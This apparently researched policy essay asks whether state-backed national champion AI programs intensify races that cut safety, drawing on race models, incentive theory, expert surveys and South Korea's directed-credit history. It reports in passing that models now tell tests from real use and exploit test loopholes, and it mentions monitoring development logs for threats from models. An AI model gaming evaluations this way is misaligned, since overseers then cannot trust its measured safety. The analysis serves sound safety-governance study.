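# Do national champion AI programs on the developmental-state model intensify races that reduce safety?

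## The developmental state, sovereign AI and the question asked

A developmental state is a government that steers finance and firms toward chosen industries to catch up with richer countries. Postwar Japan is the standard example. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) promoted industries such as petrochemicals and electronics, pressed for large-scale production and limited its funding to a small group of companies. In the classic account, *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, the political scientist Chalmers Johnson (1982) placed Japan between the communist command economies and the mixed economies of the West. He argued that one cannot understand the speed and form of Japanese growth without considering MITI's role, but granted that MITI was one agency among several and that the state did not always dominate. He also warned foreign observers that Japan had made sacrifices for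 its achievements.

Several governments now promote artificial intelligence with methods similar to those South Korea and Taiwan used to industrialize. These governments pick domestic developers, give them money, data and chips, and judge them by how quickly they catch up with the leading models. The worry is that these developers will spend less on safety than they otherwise would.

A national champion is a domestic firm that the state selects and supports to compete with foreign leaders. Mistral is France's main national champion in AI. A sovereign AI program is a state effort to build capable AI models at home and keep them under domestic control. India's program, the IndiaAI Mission, is worth about $1.14 billion. *Sovereign AI* (2025) describes it as a mix of state investment in computing infrastructure and model-building by private firms such as Sarvam AI. Saudi Arabia launched a state-backed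 company, HUMAIN, to develop Arabic models.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed AI projects across 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). The total depends on what CNAS includes. The published method of its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes the United States and China and admits model projects with as little as $250,000 of public money. Four-fifths of the new projects in the first half of 2026 were infrastructure, such as data centers. Programs that choose developers and have them train competitive models most resemble the developmental-state approach, but they are a small part of the total.

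### What safety means, and who pays for its absence

Safety here covers four kinds of work. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and failures before releasing it. They also build safeguards against misuse. Anthropic (2026), the American developer of the Claude models, describes classifiers that scan a model's inputs and outputs and block harmful material, mainly help with chemical and biological weapons. Developers monitor their systems too, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a plan to log all critical development work and search the logs for threats from staff or models. Finally, developers stay prepared to delay a release. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) consider a company responsible if it will hold back a system until it has established that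 the system is safe, and will abandon a project that cannot meet a high bar.

Published policies are weak evidence of any of this. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that twelve companies issued or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such initiatives remain voluntary. The outcome that matters is safety performance, meaning measured results on tests, incidents and safeguards.

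Developers have some reason to do the work anyway, since customers avoid products that hurt them. That reason doesn't apply when the product harms someone else. Askell and colleagues give the example of a car with a faulty brake caliper, which endangers pedestrians who never bought the car. Similarly, a biased tool for pre-trial risk assessment harms defendants, but the court system buys it. A failure inside a critical system could harm a large part of society at once, with losses beyond what the company or its insurer could pay, and future generations can neither sue nor switch to another product. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, makes the same point quantitatively. If there are N similar laboratories and a catastrophe would ruin them all, each one takes into account only about 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds, but keeps all of the private gain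 from going faster. This calculation leaves out losses to everyone except the laboratories.

A safety-reducing race is a contest in which each developer spends less on safety because it fears falling behind. Neglect of outsiders is not enough to make a race, since a monopolist would neglect them too. Askell and colleagues describe a race in which one company cuts its safety work to move faster, which raises its expected rank and lowers everyone else's. The others then cut theirs to recover, and the companies end up in roughly the order they started in, with riskier systems. The argument requires a real advantage to coming first, and they admit that AI may not offer one, because followers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They also argue that drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom because regulation, liability and market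 forces have raised the minimum level of safety.

Anthropic's own conduct is a fair illustration. Until February 2026 the company promised to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The policy in force since July 2026 commits it to delay only when it clearly leads with a highly capable model, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Fear of rivals was one of several reasons for the change. Anthropic also cites tests too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and security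 standards that no company can meet alone.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers behavioural evidence that bears more directly on catch-up programs. Players in its simplified game were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they lagged behind their opponent, and a national champion nearly always starts behind. However, players in a game are only a rough proxy for firms with customers, staff and a ministry to answer to.

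### How a program could lower safety, or raise it

State support could increase risk by adding competitors or strengthening weak ones. In Gan's model, more laboratories make each one race harder, as long as the extra laboratories do not raise the industry's total danger at a given pace. If each new laboratory brings its own danger, individual laboratories may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. These results apply to firms competing for the same prize. CNAS finds that sovereign models trained from scratch all lag far behind the leaders, which suggests that most of them put little pressure on the frontier today, though they may put plenty on each other.

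A program could also reward speed and capability over caution, even if it creates no new rivals. Suppose a ministry ranks developers by benchmark scores and withdraws support from the lowest, as in South Korea's contest to choose national AI models. A developer that uses chips for safety research then has fewer left for raising its score, and it gets no credit for that research unless safety counts in the ranking. Even a lone champion has reason to skimp on safety if it faces a capability deadline.

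The least visible danger is that the regulator becomes a sponsor of the firm it regulates. A government that has staked money and prestige on a developer shares the loss when it holds that developer back. A 2024 collection of essays on AI industrial policy from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, offers a European case. France, Germany and Italy argued that strict requirements on foundation models in the EU's AI Act would make Europe less competitive, reportedly at the urging of Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Microsoft then took a minority stake in Mistral, which weakened the argument that protecting such firms would keep Europe independent. The episode is evidence that governments will fight for looser rules on behalf of their champions, but it doesn't establish whether any model became less safe as a result. Any harm could spread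 beyond the champions, because a weaker law places fewer limits on every developer, including those that never received a subsidy.

A program could also make developers safer in three ways. First, a state can merge rivals, or pool their chips and staff in one project, which leaves fewer contestants. In the extreme case in Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. A national consortium that shares results approximates this imperfectly and on a smaller scale, and it does nothing about competitors abroad. Merging also weakens one incentive for safety, because a firm that fears no competitor has less need to win customers with a safer product.

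Public money can relieve commercial pressure. Testing, careful data work and safety research all cost money, and a firm with guaranteed funds need not release a model early to pay for the next one. Whether its safety team benefits depends on what the state asks for in return, since ministers can set deadlines as tight as those set by investors.

Finally, a program gives the state the power to set conditions. Anthropic says it cannot follow its recommendations for the whole industry on its own, and that outside bodies with authority over all the relevant developers could best implement them. A government that supplies the chips already has some of that authority over the firms it supports, but the conditions it sets matter. The White House accord that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety controls and audits, but includes no penalties and no limit on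 speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from hurrying.

The state's stake in the firm gives it both the power to set conditions and a conflict of interest. The ministry that can cut off a careless champion is usually the one that would have to explain the champion's failure. Much of the disagreement over these programs is about whether the power or the conflict of interest has more influence in practice.

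### Whether the other countries are racing at all

Talk of a race may itself mislead. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School, the University of Cambridge's school of public policy, makes this case for all middle powers, which it defines as OECD and middle-income countries other than the United States and China. The essay argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, and that countries gain from using it widely. It adds that no country can build AI alone, because chips, energy equipment and data systems all depend on trade in components, which make up about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods. It accepts that the leading American and Chinese companies are competing for market share in a nearly zero-sum game, but says commentators project that contest onto nations. It calls the race metaphor "actively harmful" for middle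 powers because it reduces policy to choosing a side.

The essay recommends that governments find the weak points in their supply chains, support open-source models, use public procurement to build domestic capability and enforce competition law. In *Is AI sovereignty possible?*, Tabassi (2026) argues for a related position, managed interdependence, and warns that sovereign programs can leave duplicate or stranded public investments.

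Countries' actions give this view good support. Most governments with model projects adapt a foreign model. Of the models countries have trained from scratch, about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 2.8 trillion for China's Kimi K3. Switzerland's Apertus is one of the weaker models by frontier standards, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with Meta's Llama Scout. A government that wants a trustworthy model to translate its own files has little reason to hurry. Chatham House traces much of the middle powers' interest in sovereign AI to the legal risk of relying on foreign, especially American, cloud and AI providers.

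The argument concerns national strategy, however, and a developer can be in a race when its country is not. A firm loses by being slow if its support depends on its distance from the leading models, or if three domestic firms want the same allocation of chips. Clancy and Naugle (2026) suggest in *AI Sovereignty* that arms races might follow if governments begin to base policy on their adversaries' relative power in AI. On that account, the goals governments choose partly create the race, and an official who believes in a race can create one through a program's rules. The Bennett School also endorses the classic tools of industrial policy, so accepting its argument changes what a program should aim at but not most of the tools it can use.

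### The comparison, and the evidence for it

A developer in a program should be compared with the same developer without the program. Suppose a state-backed firm tests each model for two weeks, when thorough testing would take two months. If the firm would have tested for one week with private funding, the program has made it safer, but if it would have tested for four, the program has made it less safe. The firm looks identical in both cases, so a national champion's safety score, whether high or low, shows little by itself about the program's effect.

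Some national champions would not exist without the state. In those cases, the program's effect on safety depends on whether the champion's model has better or worse safeguards than the one the country would otherwise have used, often an adapted American or Chinese model. Programs can also change the behaviour of firms they do not fund. For example, a leading foreign firm may speed up development when it sees a subsidized challenger. A program's effects on its champion and on rival firms can therefore push safety in opposite directions.

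*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that racing may be against countries' shared interests "if it involves cutting corners on risk management". The argument depends on that condition. Liability, coordination and demand for reliable systems can all change the outcome of competition, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls for evidence of competition's effects in the particular setting. Six kinds of evidence bear on national AI programs, but none directly provides the missing comparison.

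| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models of races | Under which assumptions a subsidy leads firms to cut safety | How large the effect is in a real country |
| Economic history of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | How firms behaved when state support depended on targets | Whether AI developers will respond as manufacturers did |
| Accident histories of catch-up industries | What happened to workers and the public during rapid growth, and what brought reform | How many accidents slower growth would have caused |
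| Natural experiments, such as China's addition of safety to its officials' targets | What changed after a rule changed | Whether the result carries over to rare harms, or to harms nobody counts |
| Rules of AI programs | What a government rewards and what it can withdraw | What developers do in response |
| Measurements of AI models | How state-backed models differ from others | Whether the program caused the difference |

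Measurement is also difficult for a reason specific to AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. A national champion and a private rival with equal test scores may therefore differ in safety, and either could be the safer one.

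## What models of races predict about subsidized challengers

Much of the formal work on AI races follows *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a ceiling µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

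Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, which runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). The ceiling µ measures how much capability counts compared with risk-taking. When µ is low, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

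Armstrong and colleagues solve for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other. In the formulas below, x is a team's capability, Δ is the leader's margin over the second team, and safety never goes above 1.

| What teams know | Safety level of the winner | Average chance of disaster |
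|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 once µ reaches en |
| Only their own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ is below en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ is below e; otherwise that plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.75, with e = 0.5 and µ = 1. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team divides 0.9 by 1.5 and chooses a safety level of 0.6. It wins, with a 40% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows it is only 0.15 ahead, so it cuts its safety level to 0.3 and wins with a 70% chance of disaster. If the weaker team's capability is instead 0.3, a leader who knows this can choose complete safety, while one who doesn't still runs a 40% risk of disaster.

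Knowledge of rivals' capabilities can therefore raise or lower risk, and the average effect depends on µ. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, a close second is enough to make the winner dangerous. As µ grows, fields of uniformly weak teams become rare much faster than close races do. The safest case is the one in which no team knows even its own capability, and Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that. A ministry that publishes rankings of its developers moves them toward the public case.

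### Adding a subsidized third team

A subsidy that creates a new developer adds a third team. The formulas give these chances of disaster at an enmity of 0.5:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, three teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, three teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 63% | 5% | 3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 12% | 17% |

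When capability counts for little, the third team increases the danger whatever the teams know. When it counts for a lot and teams know only their own strength, the third team slightly lowers the danger, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. At this level of enmity, the effect reverses at a µ of about 2.7. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging groups to merge is usually the more helpful intervention.

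These averages assume the newcomer is comparable to the other teams, but a national champion usually starts well behind. The paper doesn't model subsidies, but we can apply its public-knowledge formula to them if we assume that money simply raises a team's capability. If the leader's capability is 0.5 and its rival's is 0.2, the lead is 0.3, so the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. Adding a state-backed developer at 0.1 changes nothing, because the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-placed team. If subsidies raise the newcomer to 0.4, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If they raise it to 1, it wins by 0.5, a large enough lead for complete safety. The most dangerous subsidy is therefore one that makes the challenger competitive with the leader but not dominant.

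Attaching a safety condition to the subsidy changes the result. If the state-backed developer at 0.4 must keep its safety at 0.6 or higher, its best possible score is −0.2. The leader scores −0.1 at its original safety level, so it has no reason to cut safety, and the chance of disaster returns to 40%. However, the state-backed developer can no longer win, which few ministries would accept.

A subsidy that adds the same amount to every team's capability leaves the leads unchanged. One that doubles every team's capability also doubles the leads, and it lowers the average danger from 42% to 23% when two teams know each other's strength. That reduction depends on precautions being no more of a burden for a strong system than for a weak one.

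### Luck, followers and the option to wait

In practice the better team sometimes loses. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the chance of winning rise gradually with the lead. Each state has a score k, equal to its capability minus its safety, and state 1 beats state 2 with probability 1/[1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))], where m is what they call the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 in k gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1, and a 99% chance when m is 10.

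Danger generally rises with decisiveness (m), because developers gain less from cutting precautions when luck determines most of the outcome. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6 and more dangerous when m was above it. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low in a new field and high when a technology is a new version of an existing one. A government can also make a contest highly decisive by dropping the lowest-ranked developer on a fixed date, however small the margin.

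Their historical cases are illustrations, not tests, but one is relevant to countries that fear they are behind. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster. This matters for sovereign programs, since an AI system that trails the frontier can still do harm. The more overall safety depends on the loser, the less safety each state chooses, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In the simplest version of the model, with an enmity of 0.9 and equal responsibility for safety, each state chooses only 55% of the safety level it would choose if safety depended on the winner alone. A general subsidy that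 brings in a careless follower could therefore make the leader less cautious, even if the follower has no hope of winning. For the same reason, attaching a safety condition to the follower's subsidy would have benefits beyond the follower. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose sharing technology with weak laggards, or paying them, so that they don't race.

Unlike the models above, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, allows a developer to wait and learn. It models two states whose knowledge grows by chance over time. In each period a state can hold off, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. In this model a close race can be safer than an unequal one, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model the leader is most reckless when its rival is close. The results differ because a laggard that catches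 up can reach the same performance with a technology it understands better, so it has less need to gamble. Risk is often lowest when the laggard has no hope of winning and gives up. It is highest when the laggard badly wants to win and its inferior technology gives it a real chance.

A general compute subsidy could move a developer into that position or out of it, depending on where the developer started. Stafford and colleagues ask whether middle powers should help a laggard catch up or help a leader pull away, and caution that reducing enmity may work better than either.

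In the draft's model, subsidizing safety can also backfire. In one example with low enmity, states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Above about 20%, neither state deploys anything while one is behind. Safety research that lowered the risk per attempt from 25% to 16% would therefore raise the total danger by tempting states to deploy, though further improvement would reduce it. A ministry could avoid this problem by setting conditions on deployment as well as paying for safeguards.

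*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) separates the effect of adding a developer from the effect of giving each developer more resources, which a national program usually does together. When more firms share the same total resources, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed, and the risk rises. More resources per firm always bring powerful AI sooner, but they reduce the risk if the number of firms is below a critical level and increase it if the number is above. Above that level, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. On this account, a government that merges its developers and then funds the survivor may improve safety, while one that funds five new entrants probably reduces it.

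Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a case for a government project that puts safety ahead of speed. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, such a project could also lead private competitors to behave more cautiously. A national champion ordered to catch up puts speed ahead of safety, so it lacks the priority on which this benefit depends.

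### Cheaper compute and the safety tax

The closest formal treatment of an actual policy tool is by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. Developers in their model buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. The "safety tax", a term they take from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is the extra cost of deploying a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. If Xₚ is the compute spent on performance and Xₛ the compute spent on safety, then

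performance p = B·Xₚ^β

safety s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ)

A and B measure a developer's productivity, α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system becomes to secure as it gets more capable. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The quantity s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so an s of 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding one.

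Suppose compute becomes cheaper and a developer doubles its spending on both kinds of work. Its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 and worsen by 29% if θ is 2. When identical developers choose their own split, cheaper compute still reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β. Whether a general compute subsidy is good or bad therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured well. Jensen and colleagues think a substantial tradeoff between safety and performance is probably more likely, though they also cite early evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve at similar rates as they grow.

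A subsidy to one developer also affects how developers compete. If it is large enough, the rivals can no longer compete and the winner can spend freely on safety. A program the size of India's is far too small to discourage the American leaders. The result also assumes that developers want only to win, and it weakens if they value more capable AI for its own sake.

To study moderate subsidies, Jensen and colleagues simulate two developers, one twice as productive as the other, and halve the price the subsidized one pays. When θ is high, the safest policy is no subsidy. When θ is somewhat lower, the best choice is to subsidize the stronger developer, which then faces less pressure to race. Subsidizing the weaker one, as a catch-up program does, mostly tightens the race and is the better choice only in some cases where θ is low and safety is cheap. Even subsidizing a cautious champion may not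 improve safety, because its rivals may cut corners to keep up. These results are regularities found by solving the model at many chosen values, not proofs.

Jensen and colleagues leave subsidies with safety conditions to future work. In a summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that price changes alone do not look especially promising and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit is "probably much better". The model contains no audit, so this is Jensen's judgment. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020) gives it some support, using a different model to compare rewards for safe developers with punishments for unsafe ones. In several scenarios, rewards speed up development and keep it safe, while punishment can go too far and suppress innovation.

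### What a scored contest rewards

A program can reduce safety without a race. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend more time preparing students for the test and less time developing their curiosity or character. Workers shift effort toward what the employer measures and rewards, even if nobody wants the other duties neglected.

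A simple version applies to an AI developer. Let t₁ be its effort on capability and t₂ its effort on safety. An extra unit of capability earns it b₁, and an extra unit of safety earns it b₂, whether from customers, from lower liability or from the state. Effort costs ½t₁² + ½t₂² + g·t₁t₂. The number g lies between 0 and 1 and shows how far work on one task makes the other more expensive, for example because both need the same chips and engineers. The developer does best by choosing

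t₁ = (b₁ − g·b₂)/(1 − g²)

t₂ = (b₂ − g·b₁)/(1 − g²)

The minus sign in the second line means that raising the reward for capability reduces effort on safety. If g is 0.5 and both rewards are 1, the developer puts 0.67 units of effort into each task. If a ministry then offers chips for benchmark scores, raising b₁, the reward for capability, to 1.5, effort on capability doubles to 1.33 and effort on safety halves to 0.33. At a b₁ of 2, safety effort falls to zero, even though the reward for safety is still 1.

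By the same algebra, the ministry must raise b₂ by g times the increase in b₁ to keep safety effort where it was. In the first case, that means raising b₂ by 0.25. Effort on capability still rises from 0.67 to 1.17, so the country gives up some of its progress for safety but keeps most of it.

In a contest, b₁ is the value of staying in times the amount that one more point raises the chance of staying in. With two evenly matched developers and support worth V, b₁ is mV/4 under Emery-Xu and colleagues' rule for winning. An elimination round, such as those in South Korea's contest, therefore puts the most pressure on developers near the cutoff and little on those far above or below it. Larger prizes and sharper cutoffs require a larger reward for safety, or a minimum safety standard that no capability score can offset.

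Safety is hard to measure, however, and rewarding a safety score can draw effort away from safety work that the score leaves out. A developer could train its model to refuse the questions on a known test and neglect to monitor its own staff. China has added safety to its officials' targets, which is a real trial of this problem. When some duties cannot be measured, Holmström and Milgrom recommend weakening the reward for those that can. If a unit of capability is worth B₁ to the country and a unit of unmeasured safety is worth B₂, the best reward for capability in the simple version of their model is B₁ − g·B₂, where g is the amount of safety displaced by each added unit of capability. When g·B₂ is as large as B₁, a flat grant is better than any scored contest.

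### How well the assumptions hold

Most of the race models assume a large prize for coming first. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article against loosening safety rules for national advantage, Abiri (2025) disputes that a lead in AI lasts. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If followers catch up that quickly, losing does a country little harm, and the equivalent of e in the models is low. This is a good argument against national panic, but it is less reassuring for a developer inside a program, because a ministry that keeps one firm and drops another creates a winner-take-all prize whatever the technology is like. Fast copying also spreads dangerous abilities to more developers, which makes the followers' safety matter more.

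The race models also assume that safety work slows development. Abiri objects that well-designed rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that companies report smoother development under clear governance. Much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation, so it applies only loosely to AI. Jensen and colleagues allow for the same possibility with a low or negative θ, and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. In the multitask algebra, if g is negative, rewarding capability also increases safety effort. The sign probably differs by task. Work that makes an AI system reliable helps to sell it, whereas two months of testing whether it can help with biological weapons delays the release and brings in few customers. The race models are most credible for safety work like this testing.

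The weakest step in the argument that most sovereign programs intensify races is the assumption that followers affect leaders at all. In Armstrong and colleagues' public-information case, a third-placed team has no influence on the leader, and in Stafford and colleagues' draft, a laggard with no chance of winning gives up. Sovereign models trained from scratch are mostly that far behind, so the race models still predict harm only through rivalry between developers in the same program and careless releases by the followers themselves.

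### What experts believe and what players do

Experts take the danger of racing seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts with the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, see each other's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts rated competitive dynamics 3.49 out of 5 for severity, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest score among 24 risks. They estimated a 16.6% chance that competition would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 if organizations and governments carried on as they were. With pragmatic precautions, their estimate fell to between 5% and 10%.

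Saeri and colleagues describe these numbers as summaries of expert belief, not as calibrated frequencies. The answers also can't show whether competition raises the risk of releasing unsafe systems, because the question included that higher risk in its definition of competitive dynamics. The experts rated how bad competitive dynamics would be, and nobody asked them about subsidies.

Few laboratory experiments have tested what models of races predict. Economists have often found that people take more risks in contests, particularly when the winner takes most of the prize, but they have rarely studied repeated technology races in which the risky choice also brings faster progress. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Fernández Domingos and Han, is the most direct attempt. They paired 338 online participants as rival companies. In each round, a safe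 choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would lose everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

The preregistered predictions failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The finding about players who fall behind came from a later, exploratory analysis and is fragile. It was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). The effect of the opponent's behaviour was more robust. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just made one.

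That pattern fits the models, in which one developer's carelessness gives the others a reason to be careless too. But the risk in the game fell only on the player who took it, whereas the race models concern harm to everyone. Every participant also had a rival, so the results don't show how people would have chosen without one. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns in future experiments. A version in which a sponsor funds the player in second place, with and without a safety condition, would more closely resemble a national champion's situation.

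## How directed credit, chaebol targets and export tests worked

Between 1961 and 1979, South Korea tested conditional subsidies on a national scale. Exporters got cheap loans, which they risked losing if they missed their sales targets. The targets did not cover safety, but few governments have gone as far in making favored firms earn their support. The record is also long enough to show how the arrangement decayed.

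### State control of credit

The system began in 1961, when army officers led by Park Chung Hee took power in a coup. They banned political parties, restricted the press and disbanded the unions. They also nationalized the banks during a campaign against illicit wealth, according to Rock (1993), *Can Export Services Assistance Make a Difference?*, a study for the US Agency for International Development.

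Park's government relied mainly on directed credit, which is lending that the state steers to chosen firms or industries, usually below the market rate. Kim and Cho report in *Credit policies and the industrialization of Korea* that the state owned every major bank, controlled their interest rates and directed more than half of all bank credit. The central bank automatically refinanced these "policy loans" at a preferential rate, so the banks had little reason to judge borrowers for themselves. A firm without a policy loan could turn to the curb market, a network of informal lenders that charged far more.

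Lee (1999), in *The Change of the Financial System and Developmental State in Korea*, compares the average rates on export loans and ordinary bank loans:

| Period | Export loans | Ordinary loans | Gap in percentage points | Export loans as a share of bank lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961–65 | 9.3% | 18.2% | 8.9 | 4.5% |
| 1966–72 | 6.1% | 23.2% | 17.1 | 7.6% |
| 1973–81 | 9.7% | 17.3% | 7.6 | 13.3% |
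| 1982–86 | about 10% | 10–11.5% | 0–1.5 | 10.2% |

In 1966–72, an exporter that borrowed 100 million won paid about 17 million won a year less in interest than it would have on an ordinary loan. The gap had widened after 1965, when the government raised the ceiling on deposit rates from 15% to 30% to draw savings into the banks. Interest rates on ordinary loans rose, but the government kept export loans cheap. Although the gap later narrowed, the total subsidy rose from 0.3% of national income in 1963 to 4.7% in 1980 because export lending grew.

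Inflation made the loans even cheaper. Kim and Leipziger's World Bank study *Korea* (1993) put it at around 20% a year at times in the 1970s. If a firm borrowed 100 won at 10% for a year in which prices rose by 20%, its repayment of 110 won would buy only what about 92 won bought when it took the loan, so the lender would in effect have paid the firm to borrow. Real bank rates were negative for most of the decade.

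### Export targets and the price of missing them

By early 1965 the government was setting export targets for each firm, industry and foreign market, and it gave heavily subsidized credit to firms that met or beat them. Park held a monthly export promotion meeting, which the head of the state's trade promotion agency regularly attended. Senior businessmen and financiers also joined him at the monthly briefings of the Economic Planning Board, the ministry that ran the development plans. Officials used these meetings to pass on policy and monitor firms. Joint task forces of officials and businessmen handled narrower problems with individual products, from cement to embroidered handkerchiefs.

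According to Lee, banks automatically approved a short-term loan for an exporter holding a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay for a shipment on the foreign buyer's behalf. To remain eligible, the exporter had to keep its exports above a set level based on the previous year's. The general trading companies, a few large firms that came to handle most of the country's exports, had to renew their licenses every year based on their export record.

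The state also decided who could enter an industry, so a firm that lost its favor had few alternatives. Kim and Leipziger consider enforcement "rather easy" for that reason. Most of the favored firms had borrowed heavily, so losing credit was a serious threat to them.

In the 1960s the government cared much more about how much firms exported than about what they exported. Wigs made up 10.8% of exports in 1970, third after textiles and plywood. Total exports rose from 7.4% of national income in 1967 to 27.2% in 1977. Export targets don't account for all of this growth, because the government also halved the value of the currency against the dollar in 1964 and exempted exporters from many taxes and import controls. Rock adds that many South Korean businessmen had already learned manufacturing and foreign trade under Japanese rule.

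### The heavy and chemical industry drive

In January 1973 Park announced a drive to build six industries: steel, nonferrous metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. The motive was largely military. In 1969 President Nixon had told America's Asian allies to expect less direct military support, and South Korea had no arms industry. According to *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane 2025), planners chose the materials and components that weapons need, partly because these could also be sold abroad. Foreign lenders doubted the plan. The World Bank had blocked an earlier steel mill, arguing that South Korea had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning it could produce other goods relatively more cheaply.

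The drive shifted bank lending toward heavy industries, whose share rose from 32% in 1974 to 66% in 1975. By 1978 they were paying an average of 10.1% on their borrowing, compared with 15.9% for light industries such as textiles. A new National Investment Fund took compulsory deposits from pension funds, insurers and postal savings and lent about two-thirds of them to the chosen industries. Most of the favored firms also paid no tax for five years, then often paid half the normal rate for three more.

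The planners meant support to be temporary. They expected each industry to pass through four stages in about ten years, from a minimum scale under full protection to first-class international competitiveness. They wanted heavy industry to provide half of all exports by 1980. It missed that target but reached 56% in 1983.

The plants had to be large to compete abroad, so the government preferred a few big producers to many small ones. This favored the chaebol, the large family-controlled business groups such as LG and SK. State enterprises faced the same test. Private candidates had declined to take the risk on Pohang Steel, but it had strong management, Japanese technology and an export goal from the start, and by 1981 it could compete with the world's best. The machinery complex at Changwon had a vague mission, quarreling managers and a small domestic market, and the state repeatedly changed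 its owners. According to Kim and Leipziger, the authorities had little patience with poor performers and didn't much mind whether a firm was private or public.

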